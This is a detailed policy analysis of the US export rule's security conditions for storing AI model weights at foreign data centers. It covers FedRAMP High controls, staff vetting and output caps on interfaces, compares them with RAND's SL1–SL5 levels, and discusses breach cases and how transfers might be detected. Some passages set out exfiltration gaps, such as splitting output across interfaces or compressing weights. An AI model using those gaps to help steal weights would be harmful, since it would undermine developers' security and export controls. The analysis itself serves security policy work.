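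| Later in the same summary | The security conditions protect storage in destinations with heightened risks of diversion | Secured storage only outside the listed countries |
| Overview of the weights control | Exporters may not use AIA unless the end user has the measures in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 | Secured storage in every foreign country |
| Explanation of AIA | AIA allows exports to companies located in listed countries, and "also" to companies from listed countries located elsewhere | Possibly two permissions, with security attached only to the one for other countries |

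Paragraph 8 has the same two-part structure as that last explanation, so BIS may at some point have intended to exempt sites in the listed countries. The published regulation does not contain the exemption. The general permission in § 740.27(a) covers chips and chip technology for companies in the listed countries, but not weights. Weights appear only in the additional permission in paragraph (a)(3), which applies the security condition regardless of country. The word "also" in that paragraph can refer back to the permission for chips.

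Paragraph 8 does not change this, because it restricted validated end users without authorizing any export. A company could comply with it and still need AIA to bring weights into France, and would then have to meet every condition of the exception. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reads the exception the same way, telling exporters to confirm before using it that the weights will go into a facility with the required measures. An exporter who assumed that French sites were exempt would have taken a considerable risk.

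The question mattered little to a large cloud company with universal status, since its data centers had to meet the security standard anyway. It mattered more to companies without that status in the listed countries, where they did not need it to buy chips. Under the stricter reading, but not the looser one, a French bank that licensed a French developer's model to run in its own server room would have had to bring that room up to a standard written for US government cloud services. Most companies in that position would probably have used the developer's API instead.

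Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) reads the later compliance date for the security paragraphs as covering weights sent under AIA. Covington gives that date as 25 January 2026, but the published rule has 15 January. On that reading, a developer could have used AIA from May 2025 to send weights to a site that did not yet meet the security standard, and the site would have had eight months to comply.

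BIS dropped enforcement before any of these dates arrived, so no exporter had to test this in practice, but it did not correct the text. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the government's online copy of the regulation, still contained the paragraph on weights on 7 August 2026, with the security condition unchanged.

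## Bringing a foreign data center up to the required standard

To store controlled weights abroad under License Exception AIA, a company had to use a site that met the requirements in three paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the EAR. Validated end users had to meet those and the requirements in three more paragraphs. All six paragraphs are in Part II of the supplement, which BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reproduces in full.

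| Paragraph | Subject | Weights stored under AIA | Validated end users | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Ownership | Not required | Required | 15 May 2025 |
| 14 | Baseline security of the site | Required | Required | 15 January 2026 |
| 15 | Software, networks and weights | Required | Required | 15 January 2026 |
| 16 | Chips in transit | Not required | Required | 15 May 2025 |
| 17 | Disposal of chips | Not required | Required | 15 May 2025 |
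| 18 | Staff | Required | Required | 15 January 2026 |

The later date gave operators 365 days from publication to prepare. BIS stopped enforcing the framework eight months before that date, so no operator had to finish the work.

### Ownership

The ownership test in paragraph 13 looks for influence from Macau or a D:5 country. BIS took it from the operating manual for private contractors that handle US classified information. Officials applying that manual consider several factors together, including any foreign government ownership, the company's record of obeying US law, and the source and size of foreign stakes, even minority ones. BIS added the company's finances, counterintelligence concerns about its managers and owners, and anything else that could give a foreign party influence over its management.

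The test has no percentage below which a company passes, so an operator could not be sure of the result in advance. It could at least collect the evidence, since Paragraph 3, in Part I of the supplement, already required it to report stakes held by parties from Macau or D:5 countries, along with debts to them. Companies traded on a stock exchange in one of the listed countries could leave out investments under 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, but private companies had no such allowance. For a traded company worth $10 billion, the $1 million limit applied, so it had to report a holding of 0.01 percent.

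The ownership test also covered every parent and subsidiary, so an operator whose own shareholders raised no concerns could still have had difficulty passing because of a sister company's main lender.

### FedRAMP High and the yearly assessment

Paragraph 14 required data centers to comply with NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, at the FedRAMP High level. FedRAMP is the US government's program for checking cloud services before its agencies use them. High was its strictest baseline for unclassified data, with about 410 controls, including how quickly a provider closes a former employee's account and whether it has a backup site.

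In the ordinary FedRAMP process, a provider writes a security plan describing how it meets each control. An independent assessor tests the controls, the provider fixes what failed or schedules the repairs, and a federal agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A data center in Malaysia with no American government customers has no agency to make that decision. BIS therefore asked only that the site be "consistent with" the FedRAMP High requirements and that an assessor attest to its compliance every year. The assessor had to be recognized by FedRAMP and to have completed the certification of at least one High cloud provider. Only a few dozen firms, most of them American, were recognized, and some of them had never handled a High system.

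The reference to FedRAMP High is now out of date. According to *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, FedRAMP's 2026 rules no longer use Low, Moderate and High as names for its certification baselines, and many providers no longer need a sponsoring agency. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still included *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* on 26 August 2026, so an operator trying to follow the supplement that summer would have had to work from the old baseline.

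BIS also named nine controls on top of the baseline:

| Control | What it demands |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Grant access according to a person's role, and control who may take on each role |
| AT-2(1) | Include practical exercises in security training, such as simulated phishing emails |
| CA-8(3) | Have testers try to get past the physical entry points of the building |
| CM-7(4) | Keep a list of forbidden software and block it from running |
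| CM-11(2) | Let users install software only if they have explicit privileged status |
| IR-4(14) | Maintain a security operations center to detect and respond to incidents |
| PE-3(3) | Post guards at chosen entry points at all hours, every day |
| PM-3 | Put the cost of security into budget and investment requests |
| PS-7 | Hold contractors' staff to security requirements and check that they comply |

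Two of the nine controls added little. The baseline already included PS-7 and a stronger version of CM-7(4) that blocks all software except an approved list, which makes a list of forbidden programs largely redundant. The operations center and the guards were the costly ones because both need people on shift. Staffing a single guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time workers on a 40-hour week, and nearer five after holidays and sickness. A site with two guarded entrances would therefore need about ten guards.

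Operators also had to rate model weights, and proprietary techniques for training advanced models, as "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under FIPS 199, the federal standard for these ratings, "high" means that a loss could cause severe or catastrophic harm. Weights fit that definition for confidentiality because nobody can recall a stolen copy, and for integrity because an attacker who secretly altered them could change the model's behavior for everyone who uses it.

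The high rating for availability is harder to justify. If a site in Malaysia loses its copy of the weights, the developer can normally send another. The controls for high availability include backups at a separate location, which give thieves another copy to target. The backup also needs a second site that meets the same standard, and moving it to another country would be a further export. An operator could reasonably have argued that the developer's original served as the backup, but the assessor would have needed to agree.

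### Tampering, seizure and the building

Paragraph 14 covered threats that a federal cloud provider in Virginia seldom has to consider. Operators needed software and hardware that could detect and defeat tampering, though BIS did not prescribe a specific mechanism. Server cases that record when someone opens them and machines that do not start if their low-level software has changed would presumably have counted.

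Operators also needed procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips." A company can hire guards to stop thieves, but it usually cannot lawfully resist a court order or the local police. It can make seized equipment less useful, for example by encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in another country, so that the weights on a server become unreadable once someone unplugs it. BIS did not require this for seizures, and it placed no requirements on host governments in this paragraph of the rule.

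The operator had to base its security plan on an analysis of who might attack, where the site was vulnerable, how likely an attack was and what it would cost. Under the construction requirements, server core areas could not have windows. The site also needed either a guard patrol around the clock or a perimeter intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Because PE-3(3) required guards at entry points in either case, choosing the detection system removed only the need for a patrol.

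BIS took the remaining construction requirements from a military manual, DoD's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), on how to build rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. Paragraph 14 cites three of its sections:

- **Walls (3-4.4.1).** This section contains almost no requirements. It describes the intelligence agencies' wall drawings as suggestions and allows variations that meet the same standard. The drawings are largely about sound: a standard wall lets loud speech through faintly but keeps it unintelligible, which is worth little in a hall full of cooling fans.
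- **Emergency exits (3-4.6.10).** The doors must have no hardware on the outside, an approved deadbolt, and an alarm that works at all hours and sounds on the spot.
- **Intrusion detection (3-4.17.3).** Alarms must protect the space whenever it is empty, with sensors on the doors and on any opening a person could get through. Motion sensors must cover the places where valuable items are kept, or the paths to them, though not every corner.

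The manual's section on intrusion detection is written for a military base. It calls for an alarm system separate from those protecting other facilities and lets only cleared personnel inside the protected area change the alarm settings. A commercial data center in Southeast Asia is unlikely to employ anyone with an American security clearance, and BIS did not explain who would qualify instead. The manual's requirements for emergency doors could also conflict with local fire law, since they refer to an American fire code.

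BIS left out much of what makes the manual expensive to follow. DoD requires that general construction of such rooms abroad be done by American companies using American citizens, with exceptions on military sites. Paragraph 14 does not cite that section of the manual, so an operator could have used local builders. BIS was stricter than DoD about windows. The manual calls for keeping them to a minimum, while paragraph 14 banned them from server core areas.

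### Weights on the network

Paragraph 15 made otherwise voluntary official advice mandatory for operators. They had to follow every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a 2024 information sheet led by the National Security Agency, and take the actions recommended for each of the cybersecurity goals it refers to. The sheet's advice includes verifying that model files have not changed, isolating the storage that holds weights, and monitoring the interfaces that outsiders use to reach the model. Because the advice was written for a wide audience, it is hard to apply as a legal requirement, and an assessor has to decide what counts as following it. Operators also had to keep usage logs, including of outside APIs and fine-tuning tools.

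Controlled weights had to be stored on dedicated devices that no other organization used or kept data on. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to work out how fast it legitimately needed to send out information, monitor the flow, and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the interface had to be a narrow, well-defined API that the operator had reviewed and secured against extraction.

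The six-month test can be turned into a number. Take the trillion-parameter model from earlier, stored as 8 × 10^12 bits. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit is:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 1.58 × 10^7 ≈ 507,000 bits per second

That is half a megabit per second, slower than an ordinary home connection. At about four bytes per token of text, it is roughly 16,000 tokens a second. A service answering a little over 300 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each, would reach that rate. Nearly any commercial service running the model would therefore have needed the narrow API. The rule probably changed little for such services, since they already offer customers only that kind of access.

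The limit constrained internal connections much more. To start the model, servers must load the whole terabyte from storage, and doing so in ten minutes takes about 13 gigabits per second, some 26,000 times the limit. Administrators' consoles, backup systems and the tools that install new versions can also reach the weights. Read literally, the rule required all of these connections either to run very slowly or to offer only a few fixed operations, such as loading a named model onto a named server. An engineer's unprotected remote login was a larger risk than the public API.

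The test has two gaps that an operator or assessor would have had to fill. BIS did not specify what file size to use. Compressing the weights to half a byte each halves the file, and with it the permitted rate, with some loss of quality that a thief might accept. BIS also applied the test to each interface separately. Ten interfaces, each just under the limit, could together release the weights in about 18 days.

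The supplement ends with an exemption for the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

### Chips in transit and at the end of their lives

Under paragraphs 16 and 17, a validated end user had to agree on a shipment security plan with its chip supplier. The plan had to cover approved carriers, a documented chain of custody, protection against theft and tampering, and an inspection on arrival. The company had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. When it retired chips, it had to clear and dispose of them verifiably, so that they would not end up in a cluster that exceeded its cap.

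Sites that stored weights under AIA without validated status did not have to follow either paragraph, but they still had to wipe storage media before disposal under the High baseline's own controls.

### Staff

Paragraph 18 required a vetting plan for everyone with access to the data center or its systems, and specific checks on anyone allowed to move around the building without an escort. Those checks included American sanctions lists. They also covered past employment, where the consequences depended on the employer:

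| Past employer | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A government, military or intelligence service based in Macau or a D:5 country | Excluded from unescorted access |
| A company or other party under US sanctions or on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties | Excluded from unescorted access |
| Any other organization headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country | Further vetting of continuing ties and obligations |

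The checks were based on employment history, not citizenship. A Chinese citizen who had only worked in Europe would have passed, while a French citizen who had spent two years at a Chinese state agency would not. Whether compulsory military service counted as employment was unresolved. If it did, many emigrants from Russia and Iran, which both draft young men, would have been barred from unescorted access for life. An operator would also have had to check what local employment and privacy law allowed it to ask.

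The operator also needed a program to detect and manage insider threats, following a guide from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Paragraph 18 describes its checks as additional to the personnel requirements in paragraph 13. But paragraph 13 includes little about staff beyond counterintelligence concerns over managers and owners, and AIA did not require compliance with that paragraph, so a site using AIA could most likely have ignored the cross-reference.

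### A gap list for an operator with ISO 27001

Many commercial data centers are already certified under ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification chooses which part of its business to certify, assesses the risks, and selects controls to address them. An outside auditor then checks that the system works as described. FedRAMP High instead fixes the list of controls in advance and often specifies details such as how often to scan for weaknesses. An ISO certificate is therefore a useful start, but it does not show that a site meets any particular FedRAMP High control.

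Suppose a Dutch company runs a data center in Malaysia and wants to store an American developer's controlled weights there under AIA. The company rents the building from a local landlord, which supplies the guards. Its ISO 27001 certificate covers its own network and offices, and its storage system serves twelve customers.

| Area | Already in place | Still missing | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
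| Security plan | Policies, a risk assessment and chosen controls | A plan that answers every control in the High baseline and the nine extra ones | Operator |
| Assessor | A certification body for ISO 27001 | A FedRAMP-recognized assessor with experience of a High system | Operator |
| Building | Locked doors, cameras and a reception desk | Alarmed exits without outside hardware, intrusion sensors, and a server area without windows | Landlord |
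| Guards | A guard during office hours | Guards at entry points at all hours, and a patrol or perimeter detection | Landlord |
| Storage | Encrypted storage shared by twelve customers | Dedicated devices for the weights | Operator |
| Interfaces | A firewall and logging of customer traffic | An inventory of every route to the weights, with a cap on each | Operator and developer |
| Staff | Criminal record checks on employees | Checks of past employers, including for the landlord's guards | Operator and landlord |
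| Ownership | Shareholder register | Nothing for AIA; a full review if the company seeks validated status | Operator |

The dedicated storage is probably the easiest item to buy. Because running a model takes so little equipment, the operator could have put the weights in a separate locked room and applied the strictest controls only there. That would have saved a lot of work, but only if the assessor agreed that the rest of the site had no route into the room. However, BIS wrote paragraph 14 for "datacenters," which suggests the building requirements covered the whole facility.

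The time allowed was short, because first FedRAMP authorizations have commonly taken a year or more, and those at the High baseline take the longest. Part of that time is the agency's review, which this operator could skip. If it had started the day BIS published the rule, it might have spent three months defining the scope and finding gaps and six fixing them, leaving three for the assessor's tests and report. BIS did not say whether the assessor's first attestation had to exist by 15 January 2026. Applicants for validated status had to certify only that they would be following the three paragraphs by then.

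Costs are harder to estimate because assessors set their own fees and most of the money goes to engineering. Providers have reported spending from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million on a first FedRAMP authorization, plus the cost of later assessments and monitoring. Authorization at the High level tends toward the upper end, and these figures exclude rebuilding doors and walls. Ten guards, at an assumed $20,000 a year each, would add $200,000 annually. These sums are small for a company that has just bought several hundred million dollars' worth of chips.

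### Where compliance goes wrong

Operators can be tempted to draw the boundary of the assessed system too tightly, because the assessor tests what is inside it and each server left out saves money. In the Malaysian example, the operator might include the storage room but leave out the monitoring system because it holds no weights. If the monitoring software runs on every server with full privileges, however, an intruder who controls it can read the weights. Paragraph 15 covers interfaces that reach the weights "directly or indirectly," so the operator would have to trace those routes before drawing the boundary.

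Splitting responsibility between companies leaves another kind of gap. If a chip owner applying for validated status could not itself certify that the site met every guideline, BIS required it to name the other companies involved and supply their signed certifications. The landlord in the example would have had to certify its guards and exits, and would want to be paid for doing so. For a site using AIA without validated status, the rule did not specify who had to hire the assessor or hold the attestation. Since the license exception applied only if the site complied, an exporter that relied on a tenant's assurance about a landlord's building would have borne the legal risk.

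A data center that passes its assessment can later fall out of compliance if the operator shares equipment between customers. For example, when demand rises, the operator may lend spare capacity on the dedicated devices to another customer for a weekend. The rule banned this for devices that stored weights, but it did not clearly address chips that hold the weights in memory while running the model. A cautious operator would have kept other customers off both kinds of equipment.

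Sites are exposed for longest between assessments. A site can pass in January, then its staff can open an emergency login for a contractor in March and forget to close it until the next assessment. FedRAMP deals with this partly through monthly reports to the agencies that use a service. A foreign site with no federal customers has no agency to send those reports to, and BIS asked only for access to the yearly attestation.

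Paragraph 11 required validated end users to tell BIS if they stopped meeting any requirement, to keep records for five years, and to cooperate with audits. BIS could withdraw their status if they failed to comply. A site using AIA without validated status had no duty to report a lapse, and BIS did not say whether the holder of weights already stored there had to delete them, move them or simply repair the fault.

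## Judging whether the standard would stop a state

A site that met the standard without lapses would probably have kept out most criminals, but not a leading intelligence service that badly wanted the weights. BIS based the standard on a security baseline for unclassified government data. Specialists in weight security consider that baseline one of several dozen measures a site needs to resist even routine operations by such a service.

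### Five levels of security

The usual benchmark comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. For each one, they estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company. They sorted protective measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand one class of attacker.

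| Level | Attacks a site should withstand | Typical attackers | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers | Not specified |
| SL2 | Moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority work | Not specified |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
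| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Agencies able to run more than 100 such operations a year | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few operations those states care about most | 8 |

An independent layer is a defense that should hold even if all the others fail. A site reaches a level only if it also has the measures from every level below. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, strong encryption does not stop a bribed engineer who holds the keys.

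The levels are based on expert judgment. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offered the levels as a guide rather than a certification standard, so they give only a rough indication of how secure a site is.

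In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the top level, impossible for the time being and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. Members of the RAND team later proposed a national program to reach it, in an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. They wrote for a nonprofit task force that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

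RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to the know-how behind models, which a person can reveal in a short conversation. BIS covered such know-how mainly by requiring operators to rate training techniques as highly sensitive. A foreign site that only runs finished models holds few of these secrets.

### Where the standard falls short

The table compares the requirements in paragraph 14 and the related paragraphs on ownership, software and staff with RAND's levels. The third column gives the lowest level at which each requirement is inadequate.

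| Subject | What BIS required | First falls short at | What that level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | A yearly assessment against FedRAMP High | SL3 | Continuous testing, and an elite outside team that also gets employee credentials |
| Entrances | Guards at entry points at all hours | SL3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route, with guards the building's owner does not supply |
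| Access to weights | Access according to a person's role | SL3 | No direct reading of the weights, at most 20 people able to copy them, and several approvals per copy |
| Staff vetting | Checks of past employers and an insider threat program | SL3 | Extensive screening every six months |
| Security team | An operations center | SL3 | At least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is more, with experience of state attackers |
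| Layered defenses | A general duty to plan them | SL3 | Two independent layers, each tested separately |
| Room | No windows in server areas, alarmed exits, intrusion sensors | SL4 | Protection against eavesdropping, and no phones or laptops nearby |
| Tampering | Some mechanism to detect and defeat it | SL4 | Chips that protect the weights while using them, when available |
| Storage | Devices that no other organization uses | SL4 | A physically separate setup with a few managed connections |
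| Output limits | A monitored cap on each interface | SL4 | A hardware cap on all connections combined |
| Owners | A review for influence from Macau and D:5 countries, for validated end users only | SL4 | Thorough vetting of all investors |

The standard therefore reaches roughly SL2 but not SL3, although it includes FedRAMP High, which RAND places in SL4. Several of the missing SL3 measures are fairly cheap. For example, an operator could limit who may copy the weights and require a second person's approval without rebuilding anything. The Dutch company in Malaysia could have passed BIS's assessment and still failed SL3 solely because its landlord supplied the guards.

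The cap on output is a much more expensive gap to close. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting all data leaving the protected setup to about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits per second. Under BIS's six-month test, a single interface could release 40 times as much before it had to be a narrow API. At four bytes per token, RAND's figure allows only about 400 tokens a second, enough for eight people at 50 tokens each. Companies put weights abroad to serve customers, and a site under that cap could hardly serve any. RAND calls for more research on the exact figure, and its experts disagreed sharply about whether such caps work and what they cost.

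RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief needs far less than the whole file, because compressed weights still perform well and part of a model may be useful on its own. It suggests treating the effective size as a tenth of the actual size or less. At a tenth, BIS's six-month test would have required a narrow API for the one-terabyte model starting at about 51,000 bits per second instead of 507,000.

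At the top of the scale, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues can be compared directly with the BIS controls because it is written as additions to NIST 800-53, the catalogue that BIS used. The draft adds approval by two people for operations on weights, interlocking doors at every entrance to the protected area, and shielding against electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment. None of these is among the nine controls that BIS added to FedRAMP High. The draft also requires the protected network to be cut off from all outside networks, which is impossible for a site that answers public queries. RAND suggested a special hardware device that would answer queries without ever releasing the weights, but said it still had to be developed.

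### Insiders, suppliers, networks and buildings

The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An intelligence service can get help even from a loyal employee by having a recruiter pose as a journalist or business partner and ask for something that seems harmless. It can also train agents and help them get hired, or threaten an employee's family. BIS required checks of past employers and a program to detect insider threats. Such programs are worth having because, in a Defense Department review that RAND cites, colleagues had noticed worrying behavior in almost 40 percent of cases that ended in conviction.

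An agent who had never worked for a listed government or company would have passed BIS's checks. Those checks also covered only people allowed to move around the building unescorted. Administrators who logged in remotely fell under a general vetting plan, whose contents BIS left to the operator. Thiergart and colleagues propose far deeper vetting, including interviews with references, but still doubt that a private company can do enough without government help.

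BIS's rules on suppliers focused on where products came from. Validated end users had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from companies based in Macau or D:5 countries. That condition was in paragraph 3, so it did not apply to sites using AIA, although FedRAMP High has its own controls on suppliers. But a state can also tamper with a trusted supplier's product. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from a Texas software company, and several US agencies installed it. RAND doubts that the popular software packages for running AI models would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so many other packages.

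To guard against network intrusion, operators had to follow the National Security Agency's advice, log usage, and limit what each interface could send out. These measures make it harder to extract a model through its public API. They help less against an attacker who already has administrator access or who uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and ordinary practices could not reliably defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Nearly every site that BIS expected to store weights abroad would have been connected to the internet, because its customers had to reach the model.

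The physical requirements were the most specific, and they would have stopped most burglars. They were weaker against people allowed inside. BIS did not require a second person in the server room, while SL4 makes it impossible for one person or even two to reach the weights without further approval. The standard also did little about signals that equipment gives off through walls and power lines, and BIS did not adopt the military manual's provisions on shielding.

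### The host government

Most weight security advice assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. At a data center abroad, the attacker could be the local government, acting openly and with legal authority. RAND cautions that its analysis understates the difficulty in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Its list of attack methods includes military takeover, for which it cites reporting on how Myanmar's army moved in on the country's telecoms companies.

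If the host government seizes the servers, encryption with keys held abroad protects the weights on any machine that is switched off. Running servers are harder to protect because chips normally work on unencrypted weights. Some chips can shield data during use, but according to Thiergart and colleagues, the commercial versions are not designed to withstand physical attacks. A government that controls the building would have time to attempt one.

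The ownership test considered influence only from Macau and D:5 countries, so a large stake held by the host government would not have counted against an operator. The employment check had the same limit, so a former officer of the host country's intelligence service could have received unescorted access unless the operator's own vetting plan excluded such people.

Two other provisions limited the damage without addressing weights directly. A company with universal validated status could place no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one country outside the list. That limited how many chips a government could seize, but a government would need only one copy of the weights to have the whole model. BIS could also revoke a company's status in a country if either government ended their agreement. The company would then lose access to new chips, but that would not retrieve weights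 the host had already copied.

Being on the list of trusted countries does not remove the risk either. The United Kingdom was one of the 18 listed partners, and according to press reports, its government secretly ordered Apple in early 2025 to provide access to encrypted customer data. An order to copy model weights would be a much larger step between allies, and there is no public evidence that any listed partner has issued one. But the security standard gave operators no legal basis for refusing such an order.

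### What breaches of accredited clouds have shown

The best-documented case is the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. Attackers linked to China obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge credentials. They read mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the mailbox of the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, through logs it had paid extra for.

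The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key, which it should have retired years earlier. The board recommended that FedRAMP be able to carry out special reviews of authorized services after serious incidents.

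Federal agencies used the affected service under a FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level, so the case does not directly test the High baseline. But it shows how much detection can depend on a customer. BIS required operators to monitor their own systems and run a security operations center, but a data center in Malaysia with no U.S. government clients would not have had the State Department monitoring as well.

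Microsoft disclosed another intrusion in January 2024. Russian intelligence had entered through an old test account without multifactor authentication, then read the email of senior executives and security staff. Microsoft reported in March that the attackers had used what they found to reach some of its source code. The test account was in an obscure part of the company's own network, the sort of system an operator might leave outside the boundary of an assessment.

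In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the skill to judge what the commands did. Microsoft said it had ended the practice, and nobody has shown that it led to a theft. The arrangement suggests that an escort is a weak safeguard when the person being escorted knows far more than the escort. BIS also relied on escorts, since its specific staff checks applied only to people without an escort.

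These cases show that a provider can hold an accreditation and still have weaknesses that a state finds first. They cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because successful defenses rarely make the news and many national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of most advanced state attacks.

### What developers claim

Frontier model developers have not claimed that they can withstand a determined state. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aimed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. The attackers it covered included criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but it covered state programs only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard to protect against state-level theft. It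 rewrote the policy in February 2026, so this describes only its 2025 position.

Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in February 2025, used RAND's levels to recommend how much security different model capabilities would require, but did not show how much security the company had achieved.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. It cites research suggesting that AI data centers may not withstand the most capable attackers. It also notes that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Developers had already shared the leaked models with outsiders, which is a reason to worry about every additional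 organization that holds a copy.

Current and former security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to the SL5 draft, although being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement. The draft's goal is to reach SL5 by the end of the decade, which suggests that the laboratories have not reached it yet.

### Whether a partial barrier was worth having

Defenders of the standard can reply that imperfect security is still useful because it makes attacks harder. On RAND's scale, leading agencies can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a few top-priority ones. If a site's security forces a state to use a top-priority operation, the state has to give up another target. A good baseline also keeps out criminal and terrorist groups, which BIS cited in its case for controlling weights.

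This argument is persuasive for criminals and for states with modest capabilities, but much less so for the leading states. RAND estimates that each additional operation costs them far less than developing one from scratch, because they reuse tools they have already paid for. The weights are also unusually valuable. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and later models have cost more. A state with plenty of chips might decide that training its own model was cheaper than a difficult theft, but a state cut off from chips by export controls would not have that option, and that is the state the rule most needed to stop.

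The other reply is that BIS required stronger security at a data center in Malaysia than any rule required at a laboratory in California that stored the same weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) asserted that no company yet met SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which fails even SL2. If these accounts are accurate, a state would have had little reason to attack a well-guarded site abroad when it could target a laboratory instead.

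The importance of the foreign sites therefore depended on security at home. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year and a foreign site has a 2 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the site raises the total from 20 percent to 21.6 percent. If the laboratory reduces its own risk to 2 percent, the same site nearly doubles the total, to 4 percent. With 20 such sites, the total would be about 35 percent. Strict conditions abroad would have become more valuable as laboratories improved their security, but the framework did not require them to improve it.

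The comparison with California also leaves out the host government. An American laboratory can call the FBI when it suspects espionage, while an operator abroad may have to report to the government it suspects. This difference justified some stricter conditions on foreign sites, even when American laboratories faced none, but it also justified different kinds of conditions. BIS's standard was strongest on doors, guards and yearly paperwork, and did little to protect against a host government with legal authority over the building and its staff.

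Companies are unlikely to close the remaining gap on their own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each additional layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public rather than the company. It also argues that only a government has the powers and capabilities that SL5 requires. A license condition could require operators to hire guards and an assessor, but it could not give them classified warnings about who was planning an attack.

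## Detecting and punishing an unlicensed transfer

A license requirement deters a company only if the company expects BIS to notice violations. Because BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091, nobody knows how well it could have detected an unlicensed transfer of weights. The closest evidence comes from chips, which are much easier to track.

This section covers transfers by a developer or data center that lawfully holds the weights and sends them abroad without authorization. Theft is a separate problem because thieves would never apply for a license.

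### How BIS could find out

Because developers classified their own models, BIS would have heard about a model only if its developer applied for a license or asked for a ruling. A developer did not have to file anything if it classified its model as below the published-model floor or used License Exception AIA.

Exporters had to keep records for five years and produce them when BIS asked, and ECRA lets BIS issue subpoenas. Those powers help investigators examine a company they already suspect, but not identify one in the first place. The records the EAR lists are mostly business documents such as contracts, correspondence and invoices. A developer that copies weights to its own server abroad may create none of these, and within months it may delete the server logs that recorded the copy.

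Validated end users would have reported more, though mostly about chips. Every 1 February and 1 August, they would have had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security a count for each facility, including chips they had lost, moved or resold. The count did not include weights. An earlier program for foreign data centers, from October 2024, also required half-yearly inventories of the goods received (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Since November 2026, data centers have also had to check who owns or controls their customers, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), but that duty concerns access to chips.

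Validated end users also had to agree to Bureau of Industry and Security conditions that allow US officials to inspect their sites. An inspector who finds 900 chips where the invoices show 1,000 has evidence of a violation. Counting would not reveal that weights had been copied, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An inspector could examine the access logs, but the operator's administrators may be able to alter them.

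| Evidence | Shipment of chips | Copy of weights |
|---|---|---|
| US export filing | Usually names the goods, their value and the recipient | None, because the filing rules exclude electronic transmissions |
| Carrier's records | Waybill, weight and route | At most, the volume of data sent |
| Foreign customs | Import declaration | None |
| Sender's stock | Falls by the number shipped | Unchanged |
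| At the destination | Machines with serial numbers | A file that the holder can rename, compress or copy again |

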